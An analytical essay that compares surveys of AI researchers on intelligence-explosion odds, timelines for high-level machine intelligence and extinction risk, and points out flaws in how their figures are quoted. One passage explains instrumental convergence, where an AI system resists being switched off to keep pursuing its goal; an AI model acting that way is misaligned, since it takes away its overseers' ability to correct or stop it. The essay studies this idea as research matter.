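For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four venues and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six in the previous year. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. As far as Grace and colleagues knew, this was the largest survey of AI researchers yet. Authors from the four new venues gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML, so the wider invitation probably does not explain the changes since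 2022.

Most respondents were not AI-risk specialists. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each of the 2,778 participants a random selection of the questions, so most of the results are based on far fewer people. Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but only 879 answered one about an intelligence explosion. Each of them saw one of three such questions, so each question received just under 300 answers. Because the selection was random, these smaller groups should resemble the whole sample, but chance alone could move a result near 50% by about six percentage points in either direction.

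AI Impacts also asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. This produced a large framing effect, meaning that the form of the question changed the answers. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

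To combine the two formats, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If one respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gave it 10%, the pooled chance would be 50%, even though neither believed that. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that their type of curve often fits individual answers badly, because it can match two points exactly but not three. In one case it turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. But using a more flexible curve hardly changed the pooled results.

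### The questions about an intelligence explosion

One group of respondents rated the argument that a feedback loop in AI-run research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Each chose one of five probability ranges for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

Another group assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated the chance that machine intelligence would then cause the worldwide pace of technological improvement to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years and within thirty years. The remaining group made the same assumption and estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" after the same intervals.

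The medians barely moved in seven years:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
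| Machines vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The answers are reasonably consistent. The typical respondent thought a tenfold speed-up unlikely within two years of HLMI and likely within thirty, and gave roughly even odds to an argument for a change that would take less than five. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial weight. That summary is fair if an explosion has to be fast. Someone who also counts a tenfold speed-up that takes 25 years could cite the 80% estimate for thirty years and conclude that the median participant did expect one.

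The estimates for vastly better machines are harder to interpret because AI Impacts defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine no smarter than a good lawyer could qualify if it cost a thousandth as much, but it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Even with this broad definition, the two-year median was only 10%, the same as Müller and Bostrom found in 2012–2013 with a looser definition of HLMI.

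Oddly, these medians stayed the same while expectations about dates changed so much. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Respondents may have seen ChatGPT as evidence about when HLMI would arrive but not about what would happen next. Rounding may also partly explain the stability. People tend to answer such questions with 10% or 20%, so the median can stay the same even when quite a few people change their minds.

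None of these estimates refers to a calendar date. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the pooled 50% date in the 2023 survey, the thirty-year period would end in 2077. So even someone who accepts that date for HLMI can't use the 80% median as an estimate of the chance of a speed-up before 2075.

### The claim that 53% thought an explosion at least 50% likely

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, wrote that 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The article appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The figure comes from the question about the explosion argument, to which 299 people replied in 2023:

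| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The top three bands in 2023 add up to 53%, but the lowest of them, "about even chance", starts at 41%. The claim is therefore correct only if everyone who chose that band had a probability of 50% or more in mind. AI Impacts did not ask for exact numbers, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 53%. It may well be near the top of that range, because "about even" suggests 50%. The share who thought the argument *more* likely than not to be correct is probably much smaller, since anyone who meant exactly 50% would not count.

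The same answers could also support a sceptical headline, that 71% of respondents gave the argument a probability of 60% or less.

A more serious problem is that respondents were judging an argument, not predicting an event. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" cause a tenfold acceleration. A researcher might find this quite convincing without thinking an explosion likely, either because they expect people to go on doing much of the research for another century or because they think a shortage of computing power would probably prevent the acceleration.

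One chart in the journal version of the survey pairs the percentages with the wrong labels, so that "quite likely" appears beside 0–20% and "quite unlikely" beside 81–100%. The questionnaire had them the right way round.

More accurately, 53% of the 299 people who judged the argument gave it at least a 41% chance of being broadly correct. The share was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022, so there is no sign of a trend.

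### Full automation by 2047 or by 2116

An intelligence explosion before 2075 requires capable enough AI to arrive in time, and respondents' forecasts of when it will arrive differed greatly depending on which of two questions they were asked. AI Impacts asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo human workers at every *task*. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", which requires machines to be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it.

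An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The two dates ought to be close together, but they were at least 69 years apart in every round:

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
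| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In every survey, the 50% date for HLMI falls before 2075 and the 50% date for full automation falls after it. A writer can therefore report that researchers think capable enough AI probably will exist by 2075, or that it probably won't, depending on which date they quote. Most quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

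Among respondents who supplied probabilities, those asked about HLMI gave a raw median of 50% for its arrival within 40 years, by 2063. Those asked about full automation gave a raw median of 10% for its arrival within 50 years, by 2073. Chance can't explain the gap, since 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, which was about tasks, and 774 answered the full automation question, which was about occupations.

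Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation to come later than HLMI. One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, people who answered about full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have thought of "every task" as a list of separate problems, but pictured whole people with responsibilities and colleagues when asked about "every occupation".

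Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and combines the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, which would make such AI slightly more likely than not to arrive before 2075. But the date depends on how the individual curves are combined. Adamczewski took the median, with very low confidence that it improves on the mean that Grace and colleagues used.

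Pooling also hides a deep split in the answers about full automation. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of people thought it almost impossible by 2080 and another thought it almost certain. Many researchers were confident but disagreed with one another, so a pooled 50% wrongly suggests that they were unsure.

Respondents expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers, whose work matters most for an intelligence explosion, only after HLMI arrives. This is inconsistent, because HLMI by definition can do everything an AI researcher does. They most often named computing and mathematics jobs as likely to be among the last automated. Chan and colleagues think companies may instead automate AI research before most other work. If they are right, an explosion could begin long before the dates respondents gave for full automation.

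Events since 2023 favour the earlier dates, at least for intellectual work. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems were already solving such problems in 2026. OpenAI's agents were also completing nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. These results make the 2023 forecasts a poor guide to when AI could take over research, though they don't show when machines will be able to do every job, since many jobs involve physical work.

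### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Almost everyone divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results for 2023 were:

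| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

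The means are well above the medians in all four rows because a minority gave very high probabilities. But a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

The answers about losing control of AI are inconsistent with the others. Extinction through a loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, yet respondents gave it a higher estimate. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that respondents might have found a specific story easier to believe than a general statement. Noise was a reasonable guess in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question, but it is less convincing now that the pattern has recurred in much larger groups. If a few extra words can double the median, the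 exact figure is not very reliable, but in every version the typical respondent did not regard the risk as negligible.

These questions come close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk because "disempowerment" covers permanent loss of control as well as death. The answers therefore aren't estimates of extinction alone, and Grace concedes in the FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small part of them. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction.

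Concern about extremely bad outcomes did not rise as HLMI seemed to get closer. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in all three rounds. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

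None of the four questions mentioned an intelligence explosion, and the only one with a time limit ran to 2123, which is well past 2075. These figures therefore cannot serve as the outcome term in the formula, and neither can the answers that Müller and Bostrom collected.

A hypothetical respondent who gave the median answers, a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI and a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, could consistently put the chance of disaster in futures with such a speed-up anywhere from zero to 25%. It would be zero if all of the danger came from other futures, and 25% (5% divided by 20%) if all of it came from futures with the speed-up.

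Comparing the extinction estimates of people who found the explosion argument convincing with those of people who did not could narrow this down. Grace and colleagues' paper doesn't include this comparison, but another researcher could make it, because the anonymised data are public and nearly everyone who judged the argument also estimated the long-run effects of HLMI. It would cover about 300 people and would still not show what they thought an explosion would do.

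The paper compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table lists a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The separate questions about extinction produced a smaller and more believable difference, with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little. Even this difference doesn't show that reflection makes people more worried, since worried people may think about the subject more.

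### Other worries, and what respondents wanted done

A risk can also count as major if people rank it above others. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, and 86% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for "extreme" concern, behind scenarios including inequality and biased decisions.

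Grace and colleagues point out that people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that respondents thought deepfakes would do more damage than a rogue AI. The list also did not include an intelligence explosion, which could make several of the listed scenarios worse.

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. One of the main arguments for AI risk, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a highly capable system might pursue exactly the goal people gave it and ruin things they had forgotten to mention. In the same survey, 54% thought this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on at present than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

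The respondents also did not generally want to slow AI down. When AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one. Most evidently did not conclude from a 5% chance of disaster that slower progress would be better. Some may have thought that delay would bring its own dangers, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

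### The dispute over the method

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several researchers' criticisms of the 2023 survey soon after its results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat, and that some told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

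The second point is correct about the question on long-run effects and two of the three questions on an intelligence explosion. But it doesn't undermine the extinction results, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not include that assumption and produced similar or higher estimates. Dietterich's broader complaint, that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. Respondents spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole survey, by Grace and colleagues' estimate, and did not have to give reasons for their answers.

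Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. This seriously limits what the survey can show about an intelligence explosion, because a respondent who gave extinction a 10% chance might have been thinking of runaway self-improvement, an engineered virus or a war between states with AI weapons.

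Other critics doubted that the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that busy senior people would do the same, leaving less senior researchers and people keen to be heard. Mitchell was right that senior researchers responded less often, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited authors in general. This made little difference to the results, because 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

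Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish at those conferences might have put more weight on present harms such as discrimination, but the survey can't show whether they would have given lower probabilities of extinction.

In the FAQ, Grace argues that worried people did not take part in large enough numbers to distort the results. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey covered extinction. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95% of them reached the end. Critics had mistaken the random assignment of questions for people skipping them. Grace's best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human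 machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI.

That addresses the suspicion that too many worried people answered, but too many sceptics may also have stayed away. Dietterich is one example, and 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share giving it 10% or more would have been 32% instead of 38%, and the share giving it 5% or more would have been 49% instead of 58%. The median would have fallen just below 5%, but a large minority would still have seen a substantial risk.

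The main uncertainty is about the much larger group who never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents by gender, region, seniority and type of employer, and found no differences big enough to change the results much. This comparison can't show whether people stayed away because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. The 15% response rate is nevertheless ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace contrasts it with the 4% for a larger survey of AI researchers that a team at University College London published in 2025.

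The surveys' funding has also drawn suspicion. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance, which limits their freedom to pick convenient results. Registration doesn't prevent sponsors' interests from affecting the choice of questions, which was Dietterich's concern.

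People who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. In an experiment connected with the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike. Grace doubts that the survey has this problem. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which can't all stand for tiny probabilities. Grace also knows of only one study that has found such a large effect. AI Impacts has not tried the same examples on machine-learning researchers, so nobody knows how far their estimates would fall.

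## Later surveys that asked AI researchers what worries them

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026, so its October 2023 answers are no longer the latest. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 machine-learning authors who answered in December 2024. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for full automation moved from 2116 to 2098, which is still after 2075.

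Other researchers think asking for a probability is wrong or insufficient. In four surveys since mid-2024, they have asked people to name a worry, say whether they agree with a statement, rate two dozen risks or judge how plausible a danger is. The share of respondents who seem worried ranges from 3% to 77%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

### The one thing that most worries researchers

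In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. The University College London (UCL) team found 165,226 authors and invited a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but its analysis uses only the 4,260 completed responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or other research organisations, so the survey is much more informative about academic opinion than about opinion inside AI companies.

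One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126. Fifteen categories ranked higher, including malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%).

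A category's rank depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. They counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Even combined, these five categories make up a small minority of at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That is about half of the nearly 25% who mentioned some kind of bad or careless use.

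Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. But Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. A researcher whose greatest fear is AI-designed cyberattacks may also be quite frightened of extinction, but could not say so in answering the question.

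When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed, so doubt that powerful AI will ever come doesn't explain why most respondents left out existential risk. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or give a date, so the 51% can't be used to estimate how many researchers expect it by 2075. But the figure is in some tension with the team's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence.

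The UCL team asked an open question because it distrusts surveys that ask for probabilities, and it particularly criticises the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Its main objection is that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people slightly further away, and a single percentage hides that uncertainty. The team also objects that an organisation concerned with existential risk chose the wording, which did not let respondents describe the risks in their own terms.

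The first objection is weaker against the AI Impacts figures as a record of opinion. Although a median hides disagreement, the individual answers show that some respondents gave extinction no chance and others gave it a very high one. The UCL question also doesn't show how much people worry about anything other than their first choice. None of the 51 categories was an intelligence explosion. The closest was the speed of AI development, at 1.6%.

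### Agreement that catastrophic risk deserves concern

Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 researchers on automating AI research, wanted to know why experts disagree so much about the danger. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 invited by email. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI-safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

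Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most-quoted result is that 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This statement is easy to accept, since a person who put the risk at 1% might still want engineers to keep it in mind.

The same people were much less alarmed in other answers, with 43% saying that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. The 77% therefore shows that few experts dismiss the subject, but not that most think the danger is large.

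The 42% figure is relevant to an intelligence explosion because Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to what an explosion would need. But one person could take "too far away to be worth worrying about" to mean fifteen years, and another could take it to mean a century.

Field also tested whether people knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. For example, a system told to run a factory can't do that if someone turns it off, so it would have a reason to resist being turned off even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

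According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show somewhat more familiarity: 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Some respondents knew the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, but only about 37% knew anything about the term. Many were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning. For example, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the standard principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, or had heard only the name.

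#### Tools and agents

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. One was the view that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People who held these beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner. The other cluster was the view that AI is an agent that people may not be able to control, that it will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

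Field identified the clusters from correlations between statements, so they show which beliefs go together. They don't divide the 111 respondents into two groups, and many people probably held some beliefs from each cluster. Still, the split helps explain why two competent researchers can react so differently to the same argument about an intelligence explosion. A researcher who sees AI as a tool would expect faster research to produce better tools, while one who sees it as an agent would expect faster research to produce something that may act against its makers before they understand it.

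People who knew the safety literature were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests, based on such results, that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

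The evidence doesn't establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And the sample included a few safety researchers who knew the terms and were by far the most worried. Their average scores are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. A group that small could still produce much of the correlation because it is weak.

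Field also ran a more direct test within the survey, an experiment that gave each participant one of four short texts at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. It is far from decisive, because only 87 people, about 22 for each text, reached the questions after the reading, and five minutes' reading cannot give someone much knowledge of a field.

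Some written comments came from people who had understood an argument and rejected it. One objected that trends in a graph cannot predict the future, and another that growth in computing power doesn't lead to human-level intelligence. Unfamiliarity and low concern clearly occur together in this sample, but it is unknown whether unfamiliarity causes any of the low concern.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

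A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior, and it clears up disagreements caused only by misreading a question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three survey rounds in September, October and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, so the panel consisted largely of people who study various AI risks rather than typical machine-learning researchers. The team invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and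 163 (20%) took part. The others came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, which probably attracted people who were more worried.

The experts considered 24 risks, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated any given risk. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The team deliberately left those efforts vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

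The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity. It also shows this probability for AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, the category closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
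| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Dangerous capabilities ranked first for probability and tied for first for severity. AI systems with goals of their own did not make the top five for severity, although they were about as likely as competition to cause a catastrophe and more likely than false information. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and five remained above 10% with mitigations.

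These numbers are far higher than other estimates because the Delphi threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. More than a million deaths would count, but so would a financial loss of over $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of privacy or democracy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could therefore qualify without killing anyone. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the harms on the list already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

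In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech pointed out that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. That is a fair argument for stronger safeguards, but a 21.5% chance of catastrophe doesn't imply a similar chance of existential catastrophe.

The study touches on an intelligence explosion only in its "dangerous capabilities" category, which covered systems that could cause mass harm through any of eight abilities. One of these was AI development, and others included deception, weapons design, cyberattacks and self-replication. An expert who gave the category a high score might have been thinking of runaway AI research or of a chatbot that helps someone make a virus.

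The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Some said that current AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the people who build and use it. Others thought a conflict of goals was unlikely but could be very fast and catastrophic. Field's two clusters therefore seem to exist among risk specialists too, and they remained after three rounds of discussion.

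### The survey that asked about self-improving AI

Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication, came closest to asking about an intelligence explosion. It surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that anyone who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning was eligible, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Neither Playtech's article nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* explains how Cybernews found the participants or how many people it invited.

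Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of all respondents, 30.4% called this "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible", while 7.8% thought it not plausible at all.

With 103 respondents, the 95% margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 21% to 39% for the 30.4% and roughly 54% to 73% for the combined 64%. A majority would be fairly certain if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, but there is no evidence that it did. The margin covers only random sampling error, so if worried people were more likely to answer, the true figures could lie well outside these ranges. The survey also followed weeks of public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, which could have raised the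 numbers.

It is also unclear what the answers mean, because the two accounts describe the question differently. According to Playtech, respondents judged whether a system able to improve itself would be a major risk in the next five years, so they may also have allowed for the chance that no such system would exist by 2031. According to Alliancy, the 30.4% who were very worried were judging the risk *if* AI became able to improve itself. On that reading, the answers concern only the outcome term in the formula, which is the danger once the process has begun. Under either reading, "plausible" does not specify a probability, and a "major risk to humanity" need not be existential.

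The answers about timing are more useful. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought this already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. So about 83% thought the feedback loop would exist by 2051, well before 2075, and only 2.9% thought it never would. But the description doesn't require the loop to speed up, so a researcher who believes today's coding agents already meet it may expect steady progress and no explosion.

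In the same survey, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Even so, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

### Ranking a worry and estimating its probability

Alliancy reports that more than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. But when they had to choose the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power, and only 20.4% AI systems with the wrong goals.

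The contrast between UCL's survey and AI Impacts' is much sharper, although both teams questioned people who had published AI papers, about six months apart in 2024. In UCL's survey, 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its extinction question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, according to Portfolio. If the two groups held the same mix of opinions, at least nine in ten of those who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would have named something else as their main worry. Counting all five of UCL's related categories would only lower that to about three in four.

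These answers are consistent. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance still thinks it probably won't happen, while disinformation and fraud are already happening. A person asked for one worry may well choose the harm they see every week, or the one their own work could reduce.

The question format also affects the answers, because mentioning extinction makes all respondents consider it, even those who would not have thought of it themselves, while an open-ended question draws out whatever comes to mind first. The share who chose misaligned AI from a short list in the Cybernews survey was several times the share who wrote about existential risk in UCL's open-ended one. Some of that increase may instead reflect the two years of AI progress and warnings between the surveys, and misaligned AI is also a broader category than extinction.

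In the Delphi study, even specialists' main concerns differed from their severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%. Dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%, although they ranked first for catastrophe. Relying too heavily on AI came eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. Part of this gap may come from who answered, since every expert chose concerns but only those with relevant knowledge rated each risk's severity.

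The gap between worry and probability gives some support to the UCL team's criticism. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to over 800 million expected deaths, and anyone who believed the 10% and did the multiplication would presumably worry about that more than about hype or lost jobs. Perhaps most people do not rank their worries by expected deaths, or perhaps many had in mind a permanent loss of control that left most people alive, which the AI Impacts question also covered. Some may also have written down 10% because they were asked for a number, without believing it firmly enough to worry. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by asking the same people for their main worry and then for a probability, and asking those whose answers seem to conflict to explain why.

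## Interviews with 25 researchers on automating AI research

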